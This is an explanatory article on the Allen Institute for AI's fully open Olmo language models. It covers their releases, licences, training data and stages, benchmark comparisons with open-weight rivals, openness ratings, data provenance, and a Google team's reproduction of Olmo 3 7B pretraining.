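# OLMo: the Allen Institute for AI's fully open language models

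## What are the Olmo models, and what does Ai2 release with them?

Olmo is a family of large language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle. A large language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. With further training, it can answer questions or write code. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started the institute in 2014, according to GeekWire, and the first Olmo model came out a decade later. Olmo stands for Open Language Model. Ai2 spelled it "OLMo" for the first two generations and switched to "Olmo" with version 3.

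Many developers let anyone download a finished model. Ai2 also publishes the text and software used to make the model, copies of it saved during training, and the records of the training run.

### What the weights leave out

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to turn input text into a prediction. There are usually billions of them, and the "7B" in a model's name means seven billion. The training data is the text the model learns from, which developers count in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training code is the software that runs the training, together with settings such as how far each step may move the weights. At intervals the software saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, partly so that training can resume after a crash. Logs record how large the prediction errors were at each step, where training became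 unstable, and how test scores changed.

Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers who built Olmo, calls a model "open weights" if anyone can download and run its trained weights, as with Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen (*Open Language Models*, guest lecture at Harvard, 2026). He keeps "open source" for models that also come with their training data and code. Ai2 usually calls a model "fully open" when it comes with its data, code and intermediate checkpoints.

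With the weights alone, a researcher can run a model, probe it and train it further. *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind another fully open project, describes several kinds of work that require more. Without the data, outsiders cannot check whether benchmark questions were already in the training text, in which case a high score means little. Knowing the recipe in outline also does not ensure that others can reproduce a model. Meta disclosed the data mixture behind its first LLaMA model but not the processing or training code, and models that other groups trained on an open reconstruction of that mixture did not fully match LLaMA's scores. Without checkpoints, a researcher who wants to know when in training an ability appeared has to train a new model from scratch.

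*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that nobody could run on Llama 2, because it requires the missing parts. Pythia is a suite of models that the research group EleutherAI built for scientific study. The researchers went back to late points in training and repeated the last 7% and the last 21% of the run with most of the pronouns in the text changed to feminine forms. The retrained models scored lower on a test of gender bias. Since the model, its earlier training and its code were the same in both versions, the change in the data must account for the difference.

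### The releases so far

| Date | Release | Sizes | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | OLMo | 1B, 7B | First generation |
| September 2024 | OLMoE | 7B, about 1B active at a time | Mixture-of-experts model: each token passes through only part of the network |
| November 2024 | OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B | Second generation |
| March 2025 | OLMo 2 32B | 32B | Largest model of the second generation |
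| November 2025 | Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | Third generation, with the first Olmo reasoning models |
| December 2025 | Olmo 3.1 | 32B | Reasoning model with longer training, and a 32B chat model |
| December 2025 | Bolmo | 1B, 7B | Reads raw bytes instead of tokens |
| Early 2026 | Olmo Hybrid | 7B | Combines the standard transformer design with recurrent layers |
| November 2026 | Olmicro | 275M to 2.7B | Five small models for research |

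Ai2 also released smaller updates in between. In its May newsletter, Ai2 (2024) announced an improved 7B model, OLMo 1.7, and described it as a step towards an "upcoming 70 billion parameter model". Ai2 has not released a model of that size, and the largest Olmo is still 32B.

The newest release is Olmicro, which Ai2 presented in *Introducing Olmicro* on November 30, 2026. It was the first of four releases planned for that week, and the other three, outside the Olmo line, were research agents, web agents and a multimodal model. In October 2026, Ai2 said that a successor to Olmo 3 was already in pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, with a design that combines Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers with a mixture of experts. The code, Olmo-core 3, has already been released, and *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) calls it one of the core systems behind the next generation. Until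 the new model is released, the 32B models from December 2025 remain the top of the range.

### What came with the first OLMo

Ai2 released the first OLMo on February 1, 2024. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating the Science of Language Models*, and the launch post, Ai2's *OLMo* (2024), between them give this inventory:

- the weights of four 7B variants and one 1B model, all with at least 2 trillion tokens of training
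- more than 500 checkpoints for each base model, one for every 1,000 training steps (a base model is one that has learned only to predict text)
- the full training data, called Dolma, with the code that produced it and a tool for analysing it
- the code for training, running and evaluating the models
- two versions of the 7B model with further training, one on instructions and one also on human-style preferences between answers, plus the code for that training
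- training logs and metrics

The logs may not have been complete on the first day. The launch post lists them among the contents, but further down it describes "full training logs" as still to come.

Ai2 shuffled the data in the same way for every run, and outside researchers can use the released files to reconstruct exactly which text went into each training batch. They can therefore match any checkpoint to all the text the model had been trained on by that point.

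### The licences

Ai2 released the code, weights and checkpoints under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence. It lets anyone use, change and redistribute the material, commercially or not, if they keep the licence text and notices.

Ai2 published the Dolma dataset in August 2023, six months before the model, under its own ImpACT licence. The licence terms depended on how risky Ai2 judged an item to be, not on whether it was data or a model, and Ai2 classed Dolma as medium risk. To download it, people filled in a form on Ai2's *Dolma* page with their name, affiliation, country, email address and intended use. They got access automatically once they accepted the terms, so Ai2 had a record of users but did not screen them.

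Under the medium-risk terms, people could use Dolma and build on it but could not redistribute it. They could share what they made from it if they credited Ai2, kept the notices, filed a short public report on the new work and bound their own users to Ai2's list of forbidden uses. Ai2 defined derived works broadly enough to include any model trained on the data. An outside group that repeated the OLMo training run would therefore have had to attach the use restrictions to its model, even though Ai2 released its own under plain Apache 2.0.

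On April 15, 2024, Ai2 moved Dolma to ODC-BY, an attribution licence from the Open Data Commons project. Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) explains that researchers had been using the dataset in ways Ai2 had not expected, such as guessing what closed models had trained on, building multilingual models and testing cheaper training methods. They told Ai2 that such work needed a more flexible licence. ODC-BY lets anyone copy, redistribute and modify Dolma, and release derived works under any licence. The main requirement is to state that the result came from Dolma. The change also covered people who had downloaded the data under the old terms. ODC-BY applies to the collection as a database, but does not settle the copyright in the individual web pages and books inside it.

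For the first ten weeks after the OLMo launch, the most unusual part of the release was also the most restricted. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, conceded on launch day that the package was only "close to" an open-source model and that the definition of open source was still in dispute.

### How the 2024 release compared with others

Liu and colleagues compared the release practices of earlier models two months before OLMo appeared. Most of the entries below for those models come from their comparison, and the checkpoint counts for BLOOM and Pythia come from Biderman and colleagues. Amber is the general-purpose model of the two that LLM360 released.

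| | Llama 2 | Mistral 7B | BLOOM | Pythia | LLM360 Amber | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | July 2023 | September 2023 | November 2022 | February 2023 | December 2023 | February 2024 |
| Largest model | 70B | 7B | 176B | 12B | 7B | 7B |
| Training tokens | 2 trillion | undisclosed | 0.34 trillion | 0.3 trillion | 1.3 trillion | about 2.5 trillion |
| Final weights | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
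| Training code | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Pretraining data | no | no | large part | yes | yes | yes |
| Order of the data | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Intermediate checkpoints | none | none | at least 8 per model | 154 per model | 360 | over 500 per model |

A model can have a permissive licence even if its developers disclose little about how they made it. For example, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023, *Mistral 7B*) released their model's weights under Apache 2.0, the same licence as OLMo's, along with code for running the model, but they did not describe the pretraining data or even state its size. Llama 2 came with somewhat more technical detail, but under Meta's own licence.

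The teams behind BLOOM and Pythia had already done most of what Ai2 did. BigScience, a year-long international research workshop, created BLOOM, and *BLOOM* (2022) documents training text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Liu and colleagues count its data as available, but *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) describes the public part as "a large initial subset", so its entry in the table is qualified. Pythia's developers published the full data, the code, the checkpoints and a tool for rebuilding the exact sequence of batches, and they released the models under Apache 2.0 a year before OLMo.

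Liu and colleagues list nine models between Pythia and their own, from LLaMA to Yi, none of which was released in full. Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens, about an eighth as many as the 7B OLMo, so findings about it might not apply to the newer models that people used. OLMo was released in full at a scale and quality close to Llama 2's. On Ai2's own set of eight tasks, it averaged 69.3, against 70.5 for Llama 2 7B and 63.0 for the Pythia model of similar size.

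Amber came out two months before OLMo. It was the same size and was released with its logs, data, code and checkpoints, though it was trained on about half as many tokens. According to GeekWire, Ai2's announcement described the release of data and code as "something no open models of this scale offer today". That was an overstatement, because Amber and the larger Pythia models already offered both. Groeneveld and colleagues were more careful in the technical paper. They named LLM360, the project behind Amber, as having similar goals, and claimed only to have narrowed the gap between LLM360's models and the state of the art.

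### Olmo 3 and the "model flow"

Ai2 released more components with later generations because their training had more stages. Mid-training follows pretraining on bulk text and uses a smaller mix of high-quality data. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, typically in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, for which Ai2 uses direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning (RL), it tries tasks and receives a reward for good results.

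In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) call the whole sequence the "model flow" and define it as every stage, checkpoint, data point and dependency that goes into a model. They argue that people who want to adapt a model often need to step in before the final weights exist. For instance, someone who wants a model with deep knowledge of a specialist field may do better to add the material during mid-training than at the end.

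The Olmo 3 release has a separate dataset for each training stage. The base model has three, for pretraining, mid-training and a stage that teaches it to handle long documents. For post-training, Ai2 published separate SFT, DPO and RL datasets for each of the two main variants: Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. Ai2 also released the model from the end of each stage, the checkpoints in between, logs, and the code for cleaning data, removing duplicates, training and testing.

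Part of this was an existing practice under a new name. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the second generation, already lists mid-training data and separate SFT, DPO and RL datasets. But Ai2 did release more with Olmo 3 in some respects. It published both the exact mixes it used for the base model and the larger pools it drew them from, including 9 trillion tokens for pretraining. Other groups can use the mixes to repeat the run, or select different data from the pools. For groups that lack the resources to do either, there are sample mixes of 150 billion tokens for pretraining and 10 billion for mid-training.

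Another addition, RL-Zero, is a set of 7B models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. They address a complaint about open research on reinforcement learning, most of which had started from open-weight models with undisclosed training data. If that data already contained the test questions, even meaningless rewards could appear to work as well as real ones. With Olmo 3, researchers can check for this overlap, and Ai2 removed it from the RL-Zero data in advance.

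The base models matter as much as the data, because they let outsiders start from the model as it was before post-training and train it differently. Outsiders can't do this with Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, the open-weight model that Ettinger and colleagues most often compare with their own, because it has no public base version.

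## How is an Olmo model built, and how does it compare with open-weight rivals?

### The first two generations

The main Olmo models are decoder-only transformers, the standard design also used by Llama and Qwen, which predict each token from the tokens before it. For the first OLMo, Groeneveld and colleagues closely followed the architectures of Meta's LLaMA and Google's PaLM. Their 7B model was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens of Dolma, which is about 82% web pages and 13% GitHub code, with smaller amounts of Reddit posts, scientific papers, books and Wikipedia. They trained it separately on AMD and NVIDIA chips, and the two versions scored almost the same after 2 trillion tokens.

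With OLMo 2, Ai2 focused on reducing loss spikes, sudden jumps in prediction error that waste training time and can make the finished model worse. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes several remedies. Ai2 rescaled the outputs of each block of the network instead of the inputs. It also rescaled the values that the network compares to determine which earlier tokens matter, because very large values can destabilize training. Finally, it removed training documents that contained long stretches of repeated text.

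OLMo 2 also had a mid-training stage. After training on about 4 to 6 trillion tokens of mostly web text, depending on model size, Ai2 switched to samples from a collection called Dolmino. Dolmino contains the best-rated web pages, academic papers, Wikipedia, question-and-answer threads, instruction data and 10.7 billion tokens of mathematics, nearly all of it synthetic (written by other language models). Ai2 repeated the mid-training stage several times and averaged the weights of the resulting models, a technique called model souping.

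This late stage used at most a tenth of the training compute, but it had a large effect. When Ettinger and colleagues retested the checkpoints a year later, the 7B model's average on three mathematics benchmarks was 12.7 before mid-training and 41.7 after it. Part of that gain came from training on very similar questions, since Dolmino includes the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school word problems that is also one of the three benchmarks.

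### Pretraining Olmo 3 32B

Olmo 3 keeps most of OLMo 2's architecture. The 32B reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, went through six stages:

| Stage | Amount | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs, 7% code, 3% mathematical text |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens, run twice | web pages, code, mathematics, questions and answers, worked reasoning |
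| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens | one-third long documents, two-thirds mid-training data |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.25 million examples | prompts with full reasoning and answers from other models |
| Preference tuning | 200,000 pairs | one better and one worse answer to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts | mathematics, code, precise instructions, general chat |

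The pretraining dataset, Dolma 3 Mix, began as 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Rule-based filters for spam, adult content, language and length cut these to 38.8 billion. Ai2 then deleted exact copies, near-copies and repeated boilerplate, which left 9.7 billion. A classifier sorted the documents into 24 topics, and another scored their quality.

To decide how much text to use from each topic, Ai2 trained many small, 30-million-parameter models, each on a different mixture, and fitted a regression that predicts test performance from the proportions. The mixture with the best predicted performance contained far more science, mathematics and software text than the web does. Within each topic, Ai2 removed low-rated pages and repeated high-rated ones up to seven times. In trials with 1B models, the new topic mixture improved performance on most of 54 tasks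 and slightly reduced it on 13.

### Mid-training and long documents

About 27% of the mid-training mix is web text. Code makes up 20%, mathematics 19%, questions and answers 14%, and written-out reasoning 8%, with instructions and PDFs supplying the rest. Ai2 first tested most candidate datasets in small runs, comparing a model trained on 5 billion tokens of the new data and 5 billion of web text with one trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone.

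In these trials, when Ai2 left out general questions and instructions in favour of mathematics, code and reasoning, the 7B model's mathematics average rose from 57.3 to 60.8, but its score on open-ended questions fell from 73.1 to 65.9.

Ai2 searched the mid-training data for benchmark questions and found that some public datasets contained entire test sets. It removed them, and also ran mid-training on the uncleaned data to measure the difference. The leaked questions clearly raised scores on some benchmarks, including the reading tests DROP and SQuAD. The model did better on GSM8K without them, probably because the leaked copies were formatted differently from the test.

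For the 32B model, Ai2 averaged the weights from two mid-training runs. The mathematics average rose from 48.4 after pretraining to 69.7.

The third stage extended the text the model can handle at once from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens, mainly by training on long scientific PDFs. Ai2 inserted synthetic tasks into some of them, such as counting how often a word occurs in a long passage. The extension lowered the mathematics average back to 61.4. At 65,536 tokens, the base model scored 79.7 on RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long inputs, against 80.7 for Qwen 2.5 32B and 84.6 for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

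### Supervised fine-tuning on borrowed reasoning

Ai2 calls its post-training datasets Dolci. For the supervised stage of the Think model, it collected prompts from public sources and paired them with reasoning written by stronger models. QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, wrote most of the mathematics and code answers, and DeepSeek R1 wrote those for chat and safety. Ai2 ran test cases on the code, checked the instruction-following answers automatically, and kept only those that passed.

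This is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. After Olmo 3 had learned from these examples, training it further on answers from Qwen3 32B lowered its scores.

### Why a bad answer helps

Ai2 found a different use for the same Qwen answers. For each prompt, it took one answer from Qwen3 32B and labelled it "chosen", and took another from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B and labelled it "rejected". It then trained Olmo 3 to prefer the first with DPO. In its standard form, DPO minimises this quantity for each pair:

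loss = −log σ(β × [g(chosen) − g(rejected)])

Here g(y) is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the model now gives answer y and the probability it gave y before this stage. σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms.

Delta learning, an idea Ettinger and colleagues take from earlier work by Geng and colleagues, holds that the gap in quality between two paired answers matters more than the quality of either one, so a developer can improve a model without a teacher that is clearly better than it. If Olmo 3 already solves a problem about as well as Qwen3 32B, copying Qwen3 32B's answer corrects nothing and may add that model's quirks. But if that answer is paired with one from Qwen3 0.6B that skips a case halfway through, training makes the incomplete argument less likely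 relative to the complete one. Features that both answers share, such as the Qwen models' typical phrasing, largely cancel out.

After this stage, the 32B model's score rose from 66.2 to 70.7 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and from 75.8 to 81.9 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Its scores on two tests of following precise instructions fell by about three points each. Together with the failed imitation run, these results are good evidence that training on contrasting pairs adds something that imitation does not. They are weaker evidence about how wide the gap within a pair should be, since every pair came from the same two models.

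### Reinforcement learning

The last stage is mostly reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and software scores them. It compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with a reference, runs tests on code, and checks whether responses to instructions meet constraints such as a word limit. Chat answers can't be checked this way, so another model, Qwen3 32B, grades them from 0 to 1.

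The training signal for an answer is its reward minus the group's average reward. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The update makes the correct answers more likely. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every signal is zero, so Ai2 replaces the group with answers to another prompt.

The original Olmo 3 Think had 750 steps of this training. Ai2 continued to 2,300 steps for Olmo 3.1 Think, and scores rose from 72.5 to 78.1 on AIME 2025 and from 47.6 to 68.1 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. A measure of general chat quality fell by five points. Scores were still improving when Ai2 ran short of compute and stopped.

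### Scores against models of the same period

In eight tests by Groeneveld and colleagues, the first OLMo 7B scored higher than Llama 2 7B on everyday physical reasoning (78.4 to 76.7 on PIQA) but lower on yes-or-no reading questions (73.4 to 80.2 on BoolQ). The tests did not include MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) or GSM8K. Raising the MMLU score was a main aim of the April 2024 update. For OLMo-1B, the smallest model, Ai2 measured an average score of about 60, compared with 59.4 for TinyLlama, 54.5 for Pythia and 66.5 for StableLM 2.

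For OLMo 2, the most useful comparison is the later one by Ettinger and colleagues, who ran it and its rivals through the test suite they had built for Olmo 3. All the models below are base models:

| Average score | OLMo 2 32B | Olmo 3 32B | Marin 32B | Apertus 70B | K2-V2 70B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 53.9 | 61.9 | 49.3 | 39.7 | 72.9 | 64.7 | 63.2 | 62.0 |
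| Code | 20.5 | 39.7 | 30.8 | 23.3 | 38.4 | 48.3 | 41.6 | 36.3 |
| Multiple choice, science | 75.3 | 74.5 | 75.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 | 82.2 | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Multiple choice, other | 84.2 | 85.6 | 84.5 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 89.3 | 86.7 | 86.1 |
| Open-ended questions | 79.1 | 79.8 | 80.3 | 75.0 | 75.6 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 81.6 |

Marin comes from Stanford, Apertus from a Swiss public consortium and K2-V2 from LLM360. All three are fully open, while Qwen, Gemma and Llama are open-weight models.

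OLMo 2 was far behind Qwen 2.5 in code and clearly behind in mathematics. The smaller models were also weak in code. OLMo 2 7B scored half as much as Llama 3.1 8B in code, though it beat that model in mathematics, 41.7 to 36.9. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* described the base models as often matching or outperforming Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with less compute, and the chat versions as competitive with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. In its December 2025 newsletter, Ai2 called OLMo 2 32B the first fully open model to outperform GPT-4o mini.

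Olmo 3 closed much of the gap in code. It leads Marin by wide margins in mathematics and code, though Marin is slightly ahead on science and open-ended questions. K2-V2, which is more than twice as large as Olmo 3, scores 11 points higher in mathematics, so Olmo 3 is the best fully open base model only among those of its size.

Ai2 used these benchmarks to help choose the Olmo 3 recipe, which could inflate the model's scores on them. It therefore held back four others until the model was finished. Qwen 2.5 32B led Olmo 3 by 11 points on the held-out mathematics test, compared with 3 on the main suite, and by 18 points on the held-out coding test, compared with 9. The gap with Gemma 3 did not widen in this way, and K2-V2's large lead in mathematics nearly disappeared.

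Ai2 also tested the finished reasoning and chat models:

| Benchmark | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | K2-V2 70B | Apertus 70B | Qwen 3 32B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.3 | 0.1 | 70.9 | 22.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 83.3 | 78.4 | 9.7 | 90.2 | 39.0 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 80.1 | 79.2 | 9.0 | 88.3 | 24.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.5 | 64.0 | 27.9 | 67.3 | 45.0 |
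| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 86.4 | 88.4 | 70.2 | 88.8 | 74.6 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 68.1 | 57.7 | 26.0 | 37.3 | 31.3 |

Apertus and Gemma 3 do not write out long reasoning before answering, so their low mathematics scores are weak evidence about Olmo's data or recipe. Qwen 3 32B is a fairer comparison. Olmo 3.1 Think beats it on seven of Ai2's sixteen benchmarks, two of them by less than half a point. Olmo's widest lead, on IFBench, is partly due to targeted training. About 30,000 of its reinforcement learning prompts used constraints from IFEval, a similar test, and from IFBench's own training set. Qwen leads by ten points on GPQA, well beyond that test's usual variation of about 1.5 points between runs.

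The table may understate K2-V2's performance, because Ai2 capped every model at 32,000 tokens, while LLM360 tests K2-V2 with four times as many. Ettinger and colleagues report two different IFBench scores for K2-V2, 57.7 and 46.3.

At the smaller size, Olmo 3 Think 7B trails Qwen 3 8B by 11 points on LiveCodeBench and almost 8 on MMLU. Ai2 says the gap in knowledge exists mainly because Alibaba distilled its small models from its largest one.

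Independent testing supports several of Ai2's figures. LLMBase's *Olmo 3.1 32B Think* republishes scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models: 77.3 on AIME 2025, 59.1 on GPQA and 66.0 on IFBench. All three are within about two points of Ai2's own. The LiveCodeBench score of 69.5 is much lower than Ai2's, perhaps because the two testers used different sets of problems.

### Six times fewer tokens?

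Ai2 says that Olmo 3 Think came close to Qwen 3 32B while training on roughly six times fewer tokens. A common rule of thumb for converting token counts into training compute is that compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations when the model makes its prediction and four more when the correction is calculated.

Olmo 3 32B has 32.2 billion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' *Olmo 3 32B Think*. Pretraining, two mid-training runs and the long-context stage add up to 5.8 trillion tokens:

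6 × 32.2 billion × 5.8 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations

Alibaba has given about 36 trillion tokens as the pretraining total for the Qwen 3 series. If that holds for the 32B model, the result is:

6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations

The ratio is about 6.2, so the claim holds for the base models. Ai2's accounts are inconsistent, and one gives Olmo's total as 6.2 trillion tokens, but the claim also holds at the resulting ratio of 5.8.

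The estimate leaves out failed runs, the many small experiments behind the recipe, and the post-training of both models. Post-training is no longer a small share of the compute. The extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think used 224 GPUs for 21 days, about 12% of the GPU time Ai2 spent on pretraining.

The largest omission is the compute behind the distilled data. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 generated the reasoning that Olmo 3 was trained to imitate, OpenAI models generated some of the mid-training data, and Qwen3 32B supplied the chosen answers and graded the chat responses. Olmo 3 therefore benefited from the compute Alibaba had spent on the model it is compared with. A group that wanted to repeat the recipe without outside models would first have to train teacher models of similar strength. The factor of six reflects the compute Ai2 spent on its own base model, and is a much weaker guide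 to the compute needed to reach Qwen 3's level from scratch.

### The standing in late 2026

When Ai2 released Olmo 3.1 Think in December 2025, it called the model the strongest fully open reasoning model. Few developers compete in that category. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) comes with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires.

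The best open-weight models are much more capable than Olmo. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts older and newer releases on one scale. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model with 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 and was 177 days behind closed models. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

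Raschka gives no score for Olmo, but his method can be used to estimate the minimum time by which it lags closed models. He dates a model's level by the first public closed model to reach it. The leading closed models were already ahead of Olmo 3.1 Think when it came out, so it is now more than a year behind. No public closed model reached Ergo's score until June 2026, six months after Olmo 3.1 came out. Ergo also has about 1.1 trillion parameters, about 34 times as many as the largest Olmo.

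A more exact figure is hard to give. LLMBase lists a score of 13.9 for Olmo 3.1 Think on Artificial Analysis' overall index. Opper's *Olmo 3.1 32B Think* lists 7.1 on what it calls a previous version of the index, and scores from different versions are not comparable. According to Artificial Analysis' Japanese-language page on the model, the current version, 5.0, has no score for Olmo 3.1 32B Think because no company offers public API access to the model.

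Recent versions of the index also count tasks that Ai2 did not train this model to do. Opper lists the model's score as 0% on both Terminal-Bench Hard, where a model completes tasks on a computer's command line, and a test of customer service with software tools. Ai2 trained the Instruct models to call outside tools and built Think for long reasoning.

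## How open is Olmo in practice, and what has that made possible?

### Four tests of openness

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. An AI system qualifies if anyone may use, study, modify and share it for any purpose, and the developer provides the weights, the complete code for training and running it, and "data information". Data information is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It must cover where the data came from, how the developer selected and filtered it, and where others can obtain any parts that are public or for sale.

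OSI's definition does not always require developers to publish the data itself, because some data, such as medical records, cannot lawfully be shared. Critics in the free software movement replied that people cannot properly study or modify a model without its data. When OSI tested the definition on existing models, the first OLMo, Pythia and LLM360's Amber passed, and Llama 2 failed. Olmo 3 comes with the same components as the first OLMo, so it should pass too. Because Ai2 publishes the data, Olmo 3 also meets most of what the critics wanted.

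Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands maintain the European Open Source AI Index, which grades models item by item as open, partly open or closed. Its April 2026 entry for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B covers twelve items, including the data and weights of both the base and the finished model, the training code, the documentation and the licence. The remarks are all favourable, but for the architecture the entry links to the 2024 paper on the first OLMo, and the peer-reviewed paper it lists comes from a conference held before Olmo 3 came out.

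Artificial Analysis scores models in its Openness Index for availability (whether people can download the weights, and on what terms) and for transparency about data, code and methods. Ai2 reported in December 2025 that Olmo 3 32B Think had the top score, with 16 of 18 points.

Nextcloud, a company that makes open-source collaboration software, uses a simpler test to choose models for its customers. According to Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud* (2026), a green rating requires open-source software for training and running the model, weights that users can host themselves, and publicly available training data. Nextcloud now bundles Olmo 3 7B with its software for running models locally. It wanted a model that was open and could run on ordinary computers. Its customers include Germany's federal government and Spain's largest public research organisation, though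 Ai2 does not say how many of them use Olmo.

Other models generated much of Olmo's training data, and the people who wrote the rest never agreed to its use. Neither fact would prevent a model from passing all four tests.

### Borrowed answers and unlicensed text

Sources marked as synthetic make up about 58% of Olmo 3's mid-training mix, based on token counts from Ettinger and colleagues. A small part of the synthetic data, 246 million tokens of written-out reasoning, comes from Google's closed Gemini models. Lambert describes the post-training of the Think and Instruct models as distilled from leading open and closed models.

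Ai2 publishes the text from other companies' models that it uses to train Olmo, so other groups can train on it too. But Alibaba and Google don't publish the data they trained those models on, so researchers can't find out why the models answered as they did. For example, a researcher might trace one of Olmo's habits to an answer from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, but couldn't trace it further into QwQ-32B's training data.

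Most of the web text comes from Common Crawl, and most of the people who wrote it never licensed it for training AI. Ai2 collected the academic PDFs with its own crawler. Ettinger and colleagues say that the crawler identified itself, obeyed robots.txt (the file that lists the pages a site's owner doesn't want crawled) and did not bypass paywalls. Ai2 then used language models to find and remove documents that contained personal information and were not meant for the public, such as bank statements. These made up 4.9% of the PDFs. For the original Dolma, Ai2 also offered a form people could use to request the removal of their personal data.

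Critics object that such measures put the burden on authors. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited the websites behind C4, a web dataset that Ai2 had included in the first Dolma. They found that robots.txt files now fully restricted about 5% of C4's text, and 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4. A crawl that followed the rules at the time can therefore contain a lot of text that the owners have since tried to withdraw.

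Some evidence also suggests that developers can do without unlicensed text. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text and trained two 7B models on it, for 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. The models were competitive with Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, roughly the level of the first OLMo. Olmo 3 was trained on about three times as many tokens as the larger run, so the experiment does not settle whether such text would have been enough for it.

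### Did Ai2 publish the data it trained on?

Ettinger and colleagues describe the published mixes as "the actual tokens used for base model training". *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026), by a group of Google engineers who retrained the model, seems to contradict this. It lists using "the publicly released data mix" as one of two simplifications of Ai2's recipe. That would not have been a change if Ai2 had trained the 7B model on the same mix.

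The most likely explanation is that there are two mixes. *Source code for olmo_core.data.mixes*, from Ai2's training software OLMo-core, lists one pretraining mix labelled 0625 and another labelled 0925, apparently for June and September 2025. A comment in the code indicates that Ai2 used both for Olmo 3. The September set also includes two mid-training mixes, called "ingredients", while the June set includes one. Ai2 averaged two mid-training runs to make the 32B model, so the September set probably belongs to that model and the June set to the 7B.

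Google's instructions in MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)* use the September mix as the example for pretraining and the June mix as the example for mid-training. If Google followed them, it probably pretrained the 7B model on text that Ai2 had prepared for the 32B model.

On this reading, Ai2 did not hide anything, but the only evidence is a set of file names, which do not show what changed between June and September. Both pretraining mixes also have a second version marked "official", and the names don't show how it differs. Anyone who wants to match a 7B checkpoint to the exact text it was trained on would first have to work out which list applies.

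The download of the larger pool of source text is also incomplete. According to Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool*, it contains only the web pages and PDFs, which make up about 98% of the pool's 9.3 trillion tokens. For code, mathematics and Wikipedia, Ai2 links to other datasets, some of them maintained by other organisations.

### Google's reproduction

Amirkhanyan and colleagues wanted to test MaxText, Google's software for training language models on its TPU chips. Ai2 had trained Olmo with different software on NVIDIA GPUs and published its logs, so Google could compare its own run with Ai2's step by step.

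They started from Ai2's "step-0" checkpoint, which holds the model's random weights from before any training. They converted it and checked that the two versions behaved alike. On inputs of 8,192 tokens, the versions agreed on the most likely next token 98.75% of the time, and small rounding differences between the two systems can account for the disagreements.

The pretraining run then covered about 5.93 trillion tokens in 1.41 million steps, the same as Ai2's. Besides the data mix, Google changed the learning rate schedule, which controls how much each step can change the weights. Ai2 had planned for the rate to decline smoothly over 5 trillion tokens but, halfway through, stretched the second half of the schedule to cover the full dataset. Google used a single curve from the start. At about step 1.05 million, the run lost three-quarters of its chips and continued on the rest with the same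 recipe.

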